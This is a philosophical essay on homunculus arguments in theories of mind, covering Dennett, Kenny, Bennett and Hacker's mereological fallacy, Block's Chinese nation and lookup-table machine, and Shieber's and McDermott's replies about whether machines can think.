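A critic may say that the judge's intelligence has only moved to the engineer who designed the tournament. Nizami quotes Christoph von der Malsburg, who says that a computer's homunculus is its programmer, because all planning and interpretation happen in the programmer's mind. This does not restart the regress, since the circuit keeps running without the engineer. But no engineer designed the brain, so a theory of the brain also has to explain how its parts came to be arranged so well.

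Working memory, the ability to keep a few things in mind while using them, is a good test of whether a theory can avoid a homunculus. In the 1970s and 1980s the psychologist Alan Baddeley developed a theory in which a "central executive" controls temporary stores of information. The theory did not explain how the executive knows what to do. In 1980 the AI researcher Allen Newell complained that many models still contained a homunculus, now called the executive.

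Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, in *Banishing the Homunculus* (2006), tried to replace the executive with a computer model of two brain areas. They explain it using a task in which letters and digits appear on a screen one at a time. The target is an A followed by an X if the last digit was 1, and a B followed by a Y if it was 2. The participant presses the right-hand key when a target is complete and the left-hand key otherwise. Participants have to remember the digit for a long time, remember an A or B briefly, and forget distractors such as C.

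A memory that changes quickly will lose the digit when the next letter comes, but one that resists change will never take in anything new, so the model uses gates to control when its memory changes. Its simulated prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, stores items in separate groups of cells. Its simulated basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that also help to control movement, have "Go" and "NoGo" cells for each group. When the Go cells fire, the group stores what is on the screen. When the NoGo cells are more active, it keeps what it already has. When a 1 appears, the model opens one gate and stores it. It leaves the gates shut for a C and opens a different one for an A. If an X appears while the 1 and A are stored, the model presses the right-hand key.

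The model learns by trial and error when to open its gates. Hazy and colleagues acknowledge that without a way to learn this, it would need an intelligent homunculus to operate them. A rise in simulated dopamine after a success strengthens the Go response, and a fall after a failure strengthens the NoGo response.

The task is hard to learn because storing the 1 brings no reward until an A and an X have appeared. At first the model stores the right item only by chance. When this leads to a reward, the dopamine response gradually shifts earlier, to the moment the useful item appears, and so strengthens the Go response to that item. The model thus learns the whole task without anyone telling it which items matter.

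This replies directly to Ryle's question about why the rescuer thinks of a relevant maxim and not a recipe. The strengths of the model's connections, which depend on what earned rewards in the past, make it store the 1 and ignore the C without applying a rule about relevance.

Some evidence suggests that people learn in a similar way. Parkinson's disease lowers dopamine levels, and medication raises them. The model predicted that patients would learn more from good outcomes when on medication and more from bad outcomes when off it, and an experiment found this. The result supports the model's account of dopamine, but it doesn't show that the rest of working memory works as it does in the model.

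The experimenters also choose the task and decide what counts as success, whereas people often have to work that out for themselves. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Control* notes that most models of this kind explain simple laboratory tasks but do not scale up to the complexity of everyday life. The model can therefore explain the task with the digits and letters without an executive, but it cannot yet explain how someone plans a week's work without one.

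### Dennett's theatre and the competing neurons

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett used the phrase "Cartesian theatre" for a mistake he thought many scientists still made after giving up Descartes's soul. They supposed that everything comes together at one place in the brain, and that people become conscious of things in the order they arrive there. This theory still seems to need an observer inside the brain to watch what arrives.

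One of Dennett's examples was an experiment on apparent movement. A red spot flashes on a screen, and then a green spot flashes a short distance away. People report seeing a single spot that moves across and turns green about halfway, yet they could not have known that it would turn green until the green spot appeared. Perhaps the brain delays the experience until it has both spots and can fill in the movement. Or perhaps people first experience two separate flashes, and the brain immediately replaces their memory of them. Dennett argued that neither the scientist nor the person could ever tell which had happened, and that the question makes sense only if there is a moment when the experience is presented to an observer inside the brain. He proposed instead a "multiple drafts" model, in which the brain produces and revises many versions of events at once, and none of them is the final one.

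He was right that arriving at some place in the brain does not explain why anything becomes conscious. But a homunculus argument does not establish the further conclusion that there is no fact about when an experience happens. Someone could reject the idea of an inner spectator and still think that an experience begins at a definite time, perhaps when a certain kind of activity spreads through the brain.

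Dennett later changed his mind about the parts that replace the spectator. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) still thought the strategy of *Brainstorms* basically right, but he regretted having compared the homunculi to a committee. Every circuit in a computer gets the power it needs whatever it does, but he had come to think that neurons have to compete for energy and raw materials, and that those which connect most effectively with others do best. He had therefore stopped dividing the homunculi at least one step too early. He added that neurons are not conscious, because if they were, athlete's foot would be conscious too. In a 2017 book, he wrote that neurons were more enterprising than the "obedient clerks" he had once imagined, and that the truly mindless machinery was inside them, in proteins and other tiny structures.

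Gessell and De Brigard think this change causes more trouble than Dennett realised. Psychologists divide memory from the top down, into parts that encode information and parts that retrieve it, and neuroscientists then look for those parts in the brain. But if neurons have aims of their own, the best description from the bottom up may be quite different. A network of neurons might, for instance, predict the presence of a property that appears nowhere in the psychologists' account of remembering. The brain would then contain no encoder or retriever.

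This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to match psychology to the brain, but it does not bring back the regress. A neuron that competes for energy is not doing the remembering that it helps to explain. It may even be more versatile than the "retriever" above it, which would break the rule that every level must be simpler than the one above it. The explanation can still work if mindless parts further down explain the neuron's own abilities.

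### Whether the parts have to be stupider

Philosophers have also questioned whether the parts need to be less clever than the whole. Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, imagines surgeons discovering clever little men inside a person, who connect that person's senses to the person's behaviour. This would explain a great deal about how the person avoids walking into walls. The theory that there are such men is not empty, because an empty theory could not be so obviously false. But the men would not explain what seeing *is*, just as rotating nuclei do not explain what rotation is.

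Figdor goes further and rejects the conditions of homuncular functionalism. In her view, a whole and its parts can both make decisions, as long as a mathematical model defines what counts as deciding.

Figdor's main example is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. Someone has to say whether a blurred picture shows a house or a face. In the model, evidence adds up over time, with random errors, until the total reaches one of two thresholds, and the person gives the answer for that threshold. Higher thresholds make decisions slower and more accurate. In a simple version where the evidence is as strong as the noise, doubling the distance to the thresholds raises accuracy from about 88 to 98 per cent but makes the average decision take about two and a half times as long. Researchers have since applied the model to fruit flies. If it also fits a group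 of neurons, Figdor sees no reason to deny that the neurons decide.

Figdor is right that a part can share an ability with the whole without making the explanation worthless. But her example also shows why the homuncular functionalists were nearly right. The drift-diffusion model makes deciding less mysterious by describing it as adding up evidence until the total reaches a threshold, which takes no intelligence. If neurons decide in this sense, the explanation doesn't rely on intelligent neurons. The first two conditions can be dropped, but some version of the third has to stay: at some point, the theory must account for the ability without assuming it. Figdor would add, correctly, that explaining an ability this way doesn't mean it is unreal.

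### Whether the regress has gone

Nizami argues that Attneave and Dennett never removed the regress. His first objection is that a homunculus is by definition as capable as its host, so a stupid homunculus is not a homunculus. This is mostly a dispute about a word. Attneave and Dennett proposed replacing the capable homunculus with something less capable, and the name of the replacement doesn't affect their proposal.

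Nizami also objects that one homunculus can sit inside another, but a neuron cannot sit inside another neuron. Dennett, however, needs only tasks made up of smaller tasks. The judge makes seven comparisons, each made up of comparisons of bits, but no switch is inside another switch. Nizami also asks what does the jobs that Attneave's homunculus leaves undone. In the example of the judge, other parts of the circuit do them.

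His best argument is that even Dennett's stupidest homunculi do things that only a whole person does. They say yes or no, or pick the larger of two numbers, and these are decisions. The philosopher Joseph Margolis had made a similar objection in 1980, arguing that however many simple parts Dennett divided a task into, each part would still handle information or have a purpose, and nobody knew how to get from such parts to parts that did neither.

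This objection fails when applied to the judge's ability. We can replace "the gate decides" with "the gate's output voltage is high when both inputs are high", and the explanation loses nothing. The objection is much stronger when applied to meaning. If we describe the gates only by their voltages, we no longer say that they compare numbers, and nothing in the wiring requires us to interpret the voltages as numbers. The regress of abilities has stopped, but intentionality still needs an explanation.

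Nizami prefers to say that abilities such as comparing and interpreting emerge from the activity of many neurons, and that no single neuron has them. Dennett could agree. But Nizami accepts that the evidence linking synchronised neurons to consciousness shows only a correlation, and he suggests that true emergence may be impossible to understand. If it is, appealing to emergence ends the regress as Descartes's appeal to the soul did, by giving up on an explanation.

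## Whether it makes sense to say that a part of a person thinks, 1971 to 2007

Nizami complained that only a whole person decides or compares. Ludwig Wittgenstein, an Austrian philosopher who taught at Cambridge, had made a more general point in remark 281 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He wrote that we can say a thing sees, is deaf or is conscious only if it is a human being or "resembles (behaves like)" a living one. On this view, "my brain saw the bus" doesn't make sense, so a better experiment couldn't correct it. It is like "my brain weaves baskets", said by someone who can't explain what would count as a brain weaving.

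### Wittgenstein on machines

In remark 359 Wittgenstein asks whether a machine could think or be in pain. He then asks whether the human body is such a machine, and says it comes as close as possible to being one. In remark 360 someone objects that a machine surely can't think. Wittgenstein denies that this is an empirical statement, because we say only of human beings and what is like them that they think. We also say it of dolls, he adds, and no doubt of spirits. The likeness can therefore be slight, at least in play, and nothing in the remark excludes a thing because it is made of metal.

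Wittgenstein had been blunter in the *Blue Book*, which he dictated in the 1930s. Livengood and Sytsma's *Empirical Investigations* quotes a passage in which he contrasts the question of whether a machine can think with one someone might have asked a century earlier, whether a machine could liquefy a gas. The question about gas would have been about what engineers might one day manage. But "a machine thinks" seemed to him somehow nonsensical, as if we had asked whether the number 3 has a colour.

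If the nonsense comes from how people use the word "think", it may not last. Turing, who attended Wittgenstein's lectures in 1939, expected usage to change. In a small online survey in the 2010s, Livengood and Sytsma found that 17 of 65 people thought a machine could think. Among other people, 27 of 75 thought a computer could and 27 of 56 thought a robot could, though nearly everyone agreed that computers and robots are machines. The wording clearly matters, and a survey can't show whether machines think. But a question about the colour of the number 3 would hardly divide people like this, so the comparison no longer seems apt.

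### Kenny's homunculus fallacy

In 1971 Anthony Kenny used remark 281 to accuse psychologists and physiologists of the homunculus fallacy, which he defined as the "reckless application of human-being predicates to insufficiently human-like objects". Such predicates include "sees" and "remembers". He chose the name because the crudest way to make the mistake is to imagine a little man inside the man.

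Kenny's fallacy and the regress can each occur without the other. Suppose a scientist says that part of the brain "sees" edges, and then explains with a diagram of cells how it responds to them. This explanation doesn't lead to a series of viewers, but Kenny would still object, because a piece of brain is not enough like a person to see anything. The clever little men that Sober imagined would lead to a regress without the fallacy. They would have eyes and hands, so nobody could object to saying that they "see", but someone would still have to explain how they do it.

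Misusing a word is not an argument, so, as Kenny granted, it isn't strictly a fallacy. He thought it led to one, when people infer that what is true of a human being is true of the brain. The philosopher Geert Keil, in *Homunkulismus in den Kognitionswissenschaften*, doubts that anyone reasons so crudely, since nobody concludes that a car's petrol tank rolls because the car does. It seems more likely that theorists borrow a word because they have no better one, and then draw conclusions from it that hold only for people.

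In *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, Kenny (2013) illustrates this with Wittgenstein's example of how someone might reason about Mary remembering a party.

1. The party left a trace in Mary's nervous system.
2. So her nerves have a memory of the party.
3. So when Mary remembers the party, she infers what happened from this memory.

Step 1 may well be true, though Wittgenstein thought that even this was not certain. Step 2 takes a word for something people do and applies it to a lasting change in some cells. Recording a concert also changes a tape, but the tape does not remember the concert, and playing it is not remembering. Step 3 would follow if Mary could read the trace like a diary, but she has never seen her own nerves. Even if she could inspect them, she would have to know already which event had left which trace. And people who need a diary to find out what happened usually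 don't remember it.

A badly chosen word can also lead scientists to look for something that doesn't exist. Keil's example is the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who knew that the picture at the back of the eye is upside down. Kepler first supposed that a second lens somewhere in the eye must turn it the right way up, which would be necessary only if someone were going to look at the picture.

Kenny's own account separates the possessor of an ability from what he calls its vehicle. A car can slow down because it has brakes. The brakes are the vehicle of this ability, but it is the car that slows down. In the same way, the brain is the vehicle of Mary's memory, but it is Mary who remembers.

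### The mereological fallacy

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker accused much of modern brain science of saying things about a part that make sense only of the whole. They called this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. They avoided Kenny's name for it because they had found that neuroscientists would laugh at the idea of a little man in the brain and then say that the brain itself thinks. In their view, these scientists had replaced Descartes's soul with the brain but kept the rest of his theory.

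Their rule does not cover every word, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch. It does cover flying, which an aeroplane does but its engines don't, and keeping time, which no single part of a clock does. They apply it to seeing and knowing because a creature shows what it sees and knows by what it does. The animal, not its brain, leaps out of the way when it sees a predator and moves closer when it wants to see better.

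One of Bennett and Hacker's examples comes from the zoologist J. Z. Young, who thought that a brain holds knowledge and information the way a book or a computer does. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they argue that a book contains information because someone wrote it in a language that others can read, and there is no writing in the brain. They say a person possesses information in a different way, by being able to act on it and answer questions, which a brain can't do either. Scientists can learn a good deal by examining a brain, but they can also learn about past weather from tree rings, even though nobody encoded a message there.

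This is a fair criticism of the comparison with books. The comparison with tree rings is less fair, because it leaves out the effects of the brain's traces. The change the party left in Mary's brain helps explain why she can later say who was there. A scientist who says the brain "stores information" may mean only that past events leave lasting changes in it, which then guide behaviour. That claim makes sense, and it doesn't require anyone to read the changes.

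### Whether a part can "sort of" believe

Dennett and John Searle both replied, and the exchange came out as a book in 2007. Dennett agreed that a brain does not have beliefs in the full sense, but he thought some of its parts do things so much like guessing and deciding that scientists may extend those words to them. A young child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor, with little idea of what doctors do. Dennett argued that part of a brain can similarly sort of believe there is an open door a few feet ahead. Homuncular functionalism needs the parts between the whole person and the mindless machinery to have some reduced ability of this kind.

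Hacker and Bennett answered that the child believes a little because she does some of what believers do. She says that Daddy is a doctor, and when asked where the doctor is, she says "in there" and points to his office. If she thinks the cat is under the sofa, she toddles over to look, and she may seem puzzled if it isn't there. No part of a brain does any of this. So Hacker concluded that brains sort of believe only in the sense that they are sort of oceans, because they have brain waves. He also asked whether a part that sort of believes something has a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action.

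Hacker is right that the child is a bad comparison. Dennett has a better case if he appeals to what a part of the brain contributes. Suppose some cells become active when there is an open door ahead, and their activity steers the person towards it. They do a small part of what the person's belief that the door is open does. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, defends Dennett in roughly this way. On her interpretation, a mental word applied to a part of the brain is a provisional label for the part's job, and scientists can drop it once they know how the part does that job.

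Bennett and Hacker think such labels are harmful because they look like explanations and so discourage people from looking for real ones. Their example is patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. *More Brain Lesions* describes such a patient, who holds a screw in his left hand and says that it is a matchbox. When asked to point with that hand to a picture of the object, he picks the screw every time. Bennett and Hacker argue that if we say one half of his brain knows what the object is and the other doesn't, we add nothing to what we already knew, which is that the halves do different jobs and the surgeon has cut the connection.

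They have a point, since anyone who knows which half of the brain controls speech and which controls the left hand can predict the patient's answers without using the word "knows". But the case is also awkward for them, because they want to judge what the *patient* knows by his behaviour, and his words are evidence that he doesn't know while his hand is evidence that he does. This is the kind of case where speaking of half a brain as knowing something is most likely to be useful.

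### Giving an old word a new meaning

Scientists often extend the meaning of ordinary words, and Bennett and Hacker don't object to that in itself. According to Balderas Rosas, they allow derived, analogical and figurative uses, and cases where the same word has another meaning. They praise the physicists who treated electricity as if it were a flowing liquid, because this led to a testable mathematical theory. They complain that nothing comparable has come from "sort of believing", and that Young meant "knowledge" in its everyday sense.

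This is a reasonable demand, and some neuroscientists can meet it. When Figdor says that neurons decide, a mathematical model defines what "decide" means. But people may forget the definition and fall back on the everyday meaning. The model doesn't imply that neurons have reasons for their decisions or can be blamed for bad ones. The charge of a mereological fallacy is a good objection to such inferences, but a much weaker reason to ban the words.

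Bennett and Hacker's argument also depends on a firm distinction between questions about what makes sense and questions about what is true. Humphries, in *Do Brains Think?*, mostly agrees with them but doubts that the distinction is so firm, because scientific discoveries can change people's concepts. "Atom", for example, once meant something that could not be divided, so "split the atom" would have been a contradiction. Bennett and Hacker can reply, correctly, that the word has changed its meaning. But then their claim that brains cannot think applies only to what "think" means now, and may not hold if that meaning changes too.

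Keil prefers the regress argument for a similar reason. Whatever "see" means, a theory meant to explain how people see is incomplete if it relies on a part of them that already sees.

### Searle on evidence and pain

Searle believes that consciousness is a feature of the brain and occurs there as digestion occurs in the stomach. In passages that Humphries quotes, Searle accuses Bennett and Hacker of "confusing the rules for using the words with the ontology", that is, with what exists. In his view, people learn to use the word "pain" by seeing others wince and groan, but the pain itself is distinct from that behavior.

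Humphries thinks this charge is mistaken, and he is right. Bennett and Hacker say plainly that an animal can be in pain without showing it. They claim that it makes sense to ask whether a creature is in pain only if it makes sense to imagine it showing pain. We can ask whether a man sitting still is in pain, because he could groan, but we can't sensibly ask this about a chair.

Kenny explains the connection between behaviour and mind by distinguishing symptoms from criteria. A red sky at night is a symptom of good weather the next morning, because people found by observation that the second tends to follow the first. Sunshine and a clear sky the next morning are criteria for good weather, because anyone who didn't count them as good weather would not understand the phrase. Likewise, singing a hymn from memory is a criterion for knowing it, although someone can know a hymn for years and never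 sing it.

A related objection, which is harder to answer, concerns a brain that surgeons keep alive and active after the rest of the body has died. The brain could not wince or groan, so by Bennett and Hacker's rule it would make no sense to ask whether it was in pain. Most people would still ask, and would want the surgeons to be careful. Bennett and Hacker could reply that the question is about the person, who has lost everything except a brain. But this person can't behave like a living human being either, so something other than behaviour would have to make the question meaningful.

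In response to Searle's comparison with the stomach, Bennett and Hacker concede that both an animal and its stomach digest food. They say the brain differs because anyone who opens a stomach can see digestion going on, whereas to see thinking we should watch a chess player at the board. So a part can sometimes do what the whole does. The case against the brain is that it doesn't behave like a thinker, and the fact that it is a part matters much less than the name of the fallacy suggests.

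### Chips, robots and programs

If a robot remembers where it left a spanner, its memory chip is the vehicle of that ability, as brakes are the vehicle of a car's ability to stop. By Bennett and Hacker's reasoning, it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip remembers. The same applies to a program module that its designers call the "planner", and to mental words applied to parts of a neural network. But this reasoning does not show that the robot itself does not remember, because it concerns only parts. Bennett and Hacker say explicitly that attributing thought to a computer is not a mereological fallacy.

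They think it is a mistake for another reason. People can store information in a filing cabinet, but the cabinet doesn't remember it. A slide rule gives the result of a calculation, although nothing has calculated it. They say that literally calculating requires grasping many concepts, knowing and following rules, and understanding the operations, and that computers "do not and cannot" do this.

The slide rule is a fair comparison for a pocket calculator, but "cannot" is too strong, especially for philosophers who judge understanding by what a creature does. We test whether pupils understand arithmetic by asking them to explain a step, find the mistake in someone else's sum, or use a method on an unfamiliar problem. Current language models can do all three. Keil reports that cognitive scientists complain, with some justice in his view, that remark 360 settles whether machines can think by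 stipulation when it appeals to what we ordinarily say.

In addition to good answers, a follower of Wittgenstein would still require the machine to act on what it said, as the child does when she goes to look for the cat, and to respond suitably when it turned out to be wrong. Kenny holds that even the words we use when thinking alone get their meaning from the community that speaks the language. By that standard, the machine should also take part in some of the activities in which people use the words. Turing had players type their answers so that bodies would not matter, but this removes much of the behaviour by which people judge what others believe.

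Wittgenstein didn't say how close the likeness must be. A robot that lived among people for years, and did all this as they do, would seem to satisfy remark 281 whatever it was made of. But criteria can mislead. If someone opened the robot and found a person working the controls, as in the chess automaton, everyone would stop saying that the robot thinks. Wittgenstein's remarks give much less help in deciding what other discoveries inside it should make us stop saying so.

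## Block, 1978 to 1981: a mind run by a crowd, and a machine that looks up every reply

In 1978 the American philosopher Ned Block described a robot controlled by a huge crowd of people, each doing one trivial job. He used it to argue against functionalism. In 1981 he described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply, and used it to argue against behaviourism.

### Machine tables

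Some early functionalists, including Hilary Putnam, described minds with machine tables, an idea they borrowed from the theory of computers. A machine table lists a machine's states and inputs, and gives the output and next state for each pair of state and input. Turing had described his clicking wheel with such a table. Block's example in *Troubles with Functionalism* is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

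| Input | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to state 2 | A Coke; go to state 1 |
| Dime | A Coke; stay in state 1 | A Coke and a nickel; go to state 1 |

The first nickel produces nothing and puts the machine in state 2. The second produces a Coke and returns it to state 1. The same coin has different effects, so the machine's behavior depends on its internal state as well as its input. The table gives no other information about the two states. State 2 could be a raised lever or an electric charge, as long as it leads to the right output and next state.

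The simplest version of functionalism holds that anything with a mind has a suitable machine table, and that each of its mental states is one of the states in that table. If a Coke machine had desires, state 1 might be the desire for a dime and state 2 the desire for a nickel. The theory makes the same kind of claim about people's mental states, such as pain, but with a far bigger table.

### A crowd that runs a body

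Four people could do the work of the Coke machine, one for each square of the table. One person's only job would be to change a card on the wall from "1" to "2" when a nickel arrived. Block imagines the same arrangement inside a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head. Nerves from the sense organs light lamps in the head, and buttons there control the nerves that move the muscles. A crowd of little men watches the lamps and a card that shows the current state. One man acts only when the card reads "G" and lamp 17 is on, pressing button 191 and changing the card to "M". If the men's jobs together make up a table that describes you, this body will do whatever you would do.

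In a second version, the people of China, then about a billion, replace the little men and run the body by radio for an hour. Satellites display the current state where everyone can see it. An hour is enough because a table covers what a system would do with other inputs, as well as what it actually does.

These homunculi are no cleverer than the simple clerks in Dennett's account, so they don't start a regress. Block objects that they can do everything functionalism requires, yet something still seems to be missing.

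1. If this version of functionalism is true, being in pain is the same thing as being in a certain state of the right table. Call it state P.
2. The nation and its robot have the same table as you, so the system can be in state P.
3. It is doubtful that the system feels anything, beyond what each of its members feels.
4. If it can be in state P without feeling pain, then state P is not pain.
5. So it is doubtful that this version of functionalism is true.

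Block named this the Absent Qualia Argument. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way a pain hurts. The conclusion is only a doubt because it depends on step 3, which is also a doubt.

Block is less sceptical about the crowd's thoughts than about its feelings. If the crowd carried out every process that scientific psychology finds in people, he grants, there would be good reason to say the system remembered and believed things. He explains the difference by imagining identical twins, one of whom has worn lenses since birth that swap red and green. By the age of 21, both twins call grass green and behave alike, but grass may look to one of them as fire hydrants look to the other. Beliefs don't seem able to vary in this hidden way. If one twin thought a bridge was safe and the other thought it wasn't, they would behave differently in some situation. So even if Block's argument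 succeeds, it counts against machines having feelings much more than against their thinking.

### Replies to the nation

One reply is that the nation would work too slowly for anyone to talk to it or play bridge with it, so nobody could judge whether it had a mind. Block answers by imagining creatures so slow that they look almost lifeless. Time-lapse films show them chatting to each other, and they can make sense of us only by watching films of us in slow motion. We would have no reason to deny that they think, so slowness alone doesn't show that the nation lacks a mind.

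Another reply is that nobody can picture the required crowd. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports that Paul and Patricia Churchland put the number at 10<sup>30,000,000</sup> people or more. The number is so large because a machine table needs a square for every state of the whole system. Thirty on-off switches have about a billion states, so a billion people with one square each could replace only about thirty switches. The Churchlands are right that China is too small. But each person could play the part of some neurons instead. The brain has about 86 billion, roughly ten for every person now alive. We can just about picture that crowd, and it still seems doubtful that it would feel anything.

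A better reply is that a single neuron, like a single person in the crowd, doesn't understand or feel what the whole does, so a lump of grey matter ought to seem as unlikely to be in pain as a crowd. Block agrees that no physical mechanism seems likely to have experiences, "least of all a brain". But we know that we have both experiences and brains, so we know that brains can produce experiences, and we have no such knowledge about crowds. The robot's screams are not evidence of pain either, because its designers built it to scream when we would.

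This is a fair reason to be more confident about brains than about crowds. But it also weakens step 3. If brains feel even though that seems incredible, then our incredulity is a poor guide to which physical systems have experiences. Whether the nation would feel anything remains an open question.

William Lycan suggested that the nation seems mindless because we imagine it from too close, like the visitor to Leibniz's mill. Someone the size of a molecule, standing inside a brain, might find it just as absurd to call what they saw an experience. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block admits that Lycan's example changes people's intuitions. He responds with a version in which one little man controls the robot, so there is no crowd to distract us. But then the man distracts us instead. We notice that he doesn't feel the robot's pain, and forget that the question was about the robot. The same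 reply can be made to John Searle's Chinese room, where one person also carries out every step.

Putnam had tried to exclude such cases by stipulating that a creature that feels pain cannot consist of parts that could feel pain separately. Block objects with a story in which tiny people fly spaceships the size of electrons and protons so that the ships behave exactly like ordinary matter. You move to their part of the universe, eat the food and breathe the air, and after a few years your body consists mostly of spaceships. Your neurons work just as they did before, so you can presumably still feel pain.

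The story refutes Putnam's stipulation, but it also means that we can't deny the nation a mind just because it is made up of people who have minds. Block thinks the important difference is that the spaceships leave the workings of your brain unchanged, whereas the crowd replaces them. He calls it "not unreasonable" to suppose that experience depends on those workings. That supposition is reasonable, but a functionalist thinks only their causal role matters, and the example of the nation doesn't show otherwise.

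### A better behavioural definition of intelligence

Block uses the look-up machine to argue about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all. Before attacking behaviourism, he improves its definition of intelligence. The crudest version defines intelligence as passing Turing's test. This makes intelligence depend on the judge, who may be gullible, or may fail an intelligent machine because its odd style gives it away. Block therefore drops the judge and grants, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can say what makes a reply sensible without mentioning minds.

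A machine might also give sensible replies by luck, so the definition has to cover everything the questioner could have said. And an intelligent person who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid has the capacity to reply sensibly but doesn't use it. Block therefore finally defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be".

This definition avoids the usual objection that actors can fake pain, because it is hard to see how anyone could perfectly fake intelligence without being intelligent.

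### The machine that looks up every reply

Block's machine is meant to do exactly that. It works as follows.

1. The programmers choose a maximum length for the conversation, such as an hour. They list every series of sentences that someone could type in that time. The list is enormous but finite.
2. They keep only the series in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. To make the replies convincing, they may decide to answer as one particular person, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha.
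3. The questioner types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
4. The questioner types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence.
5. It continues in this way until the time is up.

The programmers could save space by storing the conversations as a tree. After each remark the tree would hold a single reply, followed by a branch for each thing the questioner might say next.

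The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, so it meets the improved definition. But according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliant moves without having thought of any of them.

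Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. Under this view, creatures can be intelligent without thinking as people do. If we met Martians who talked, traded and wrote for our journals, it would be chauvinism to call them stupid because their minds worked differently. A machine could also do more than repeat what its programmers thought. If it had general methods for learning and solving problems, it could make a pun that nobody had put into it.

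### How big the table would be

Suppose a conversation is 500 characters long, or about a hundred words, and each character is one of 30 symbols. There are 30<sup>500</sup> possible strings, or about 10<sup>739</sup>, but nearly all of them are gibberish. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber uses an estimate that English carries about one bit per character, so each new character amounts, on average, to a choice between two equally likely options. That still leaves 2<sup>500</sup> conversations, or about 10<sup>150</sup>. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10<sup>70</sup> conversations.

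The tree is smaller because it branches only on what the questioner types. If the questioner types half of the 500 characters, the tree needs about 10<sup>75</sup> branches, which is fewer than the number of atoms. But doubling the length of the conversation brings the number back to 10<sup>150</sup>. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) estimates that the tree would need well over 10<sup>17,000</sup> stored replies for an hour of typing, even if the questioner used mostly common words.

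Block knew that the machine was far too large to build, and estimated the number of possible hour-long conversations at 10<sup>1500</sup>. He replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction. A definition has to hold in every conceivable case. Defining gold as yellow metal would be wrong even if no other yellow metal existed, because there could be one. Likewise, if an unintelligent thing could conceivably reply sensibly to everything, then intelligence can't be defined as replying sensibly.

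This is a good argument against a definition, but Turing didn't offer one. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, read Turing as claiming only that a machine that does well in the imitation game does in fact think. A machine that could never exist doesn't refute that claim.

### What a conversation can show in practice

Block's machine has a separate part for every occasion, like the machine that Descartes called morally impossible. Shieber calculates how long a conversation must be to rule out such a machine.

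He begins with how we can judge a machine's general ability from a sample of its replies. If three-quarters of the darts thrown at random at a board land on red, then at least half of the board is probably red, and the more darts are thrown, the more likely this becomes. Similarly, suppose a machine can reply sensibly to fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning. The chance that it will cope with more than three-quarters of a random sample is less than about 1 in 500 for a sample of 100, and about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for a sample of 1,000.

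On a generous estimate, the universe can store at most 10<sup>200</sup> bits. A lookup table that size would run out after about 670 characters, which is less than a minute of talk. Even if the universe could hold 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, about four minutes of talk would expose the machine. The limit changes little with the estimate because each extra character doubles the size of the table.

A very large store is also slow, because signals have to cross it. Calculations published with Shieber's later article, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), reduce the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine a mile in radius that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

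A few minutes of unrestricted conversation can rule out Block's machine for all practical purposes, provided the questions are unpredictable. A machine needs only a modest amount of storage to hold the answers to a published test and do well on it.

Dennett suggested to Block that the definition of intelligence should exclude machines whose search grows explosively as the conversation gets longer. Block replied that this gives up behaviourism, because the definition then mentions how the machine works inside. Block was right, but Shieber's calculation makes the concession matter less. The machine's size is an internal fact, yet its behaviour in a long enough conversation is excellent evidence of it. Shieber claims only to have ruled out one explanation of how a real machine might pass the Turing test. He accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, and doesn't claim to have shown that a machine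 that passes must be intelligent.

### Whether the table must be unintelligent

McDermott doubts that the table must be as stupid as it looks. He first objects to how Block has people build it. If a team of actors imagined every conversation and recorded what Aunt Bertha would say, the questioner would really be talking to the actors, after a delay.

McDermott proposes a different origin for Block's table, starting with a hypothetical program that models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to talk as she would. Compilers automatically rewrite programs to make them run faster, for example by replacing a loop that repeats an instruction three times with three copies of the instruction. Because the conversation lasts only an hour, a compiler with unlimited space could keep expanding the Aunt Bertha program in this way until it consisted entirely of instructions such as "if the questioner has typed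 this, reply with that". The result would be Block's table. No step changes what the program does, and McDermott asks at which step it stopped being intelligent.

There may be no such step, just as there is no single hair whose loss makes a man bald. The expansion also involves a great deal of hidden work, because to store every reply, the compiler has to find out what the model would have said in every possible conversation. It therefore has to do the model's thinking in advance, and the questioner would be talking to the model after a delay, much as with the actors. McDermott has shown that a table could come from a mind without any person writing the replies, but not that the table itself has a mind.

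He is more convincing about why people are so quick to call the machine stupid. They imagine a clerk who looks up the replies, and assume that the machine understands no more than the clerk does. But the part that looks up replies is only one part of the machine, and we should no more expect it to understand the conversation than we expect a neuron to. Block can accept this, because his case is that nothing in the machine, including the table, works out a reply during the conversation.

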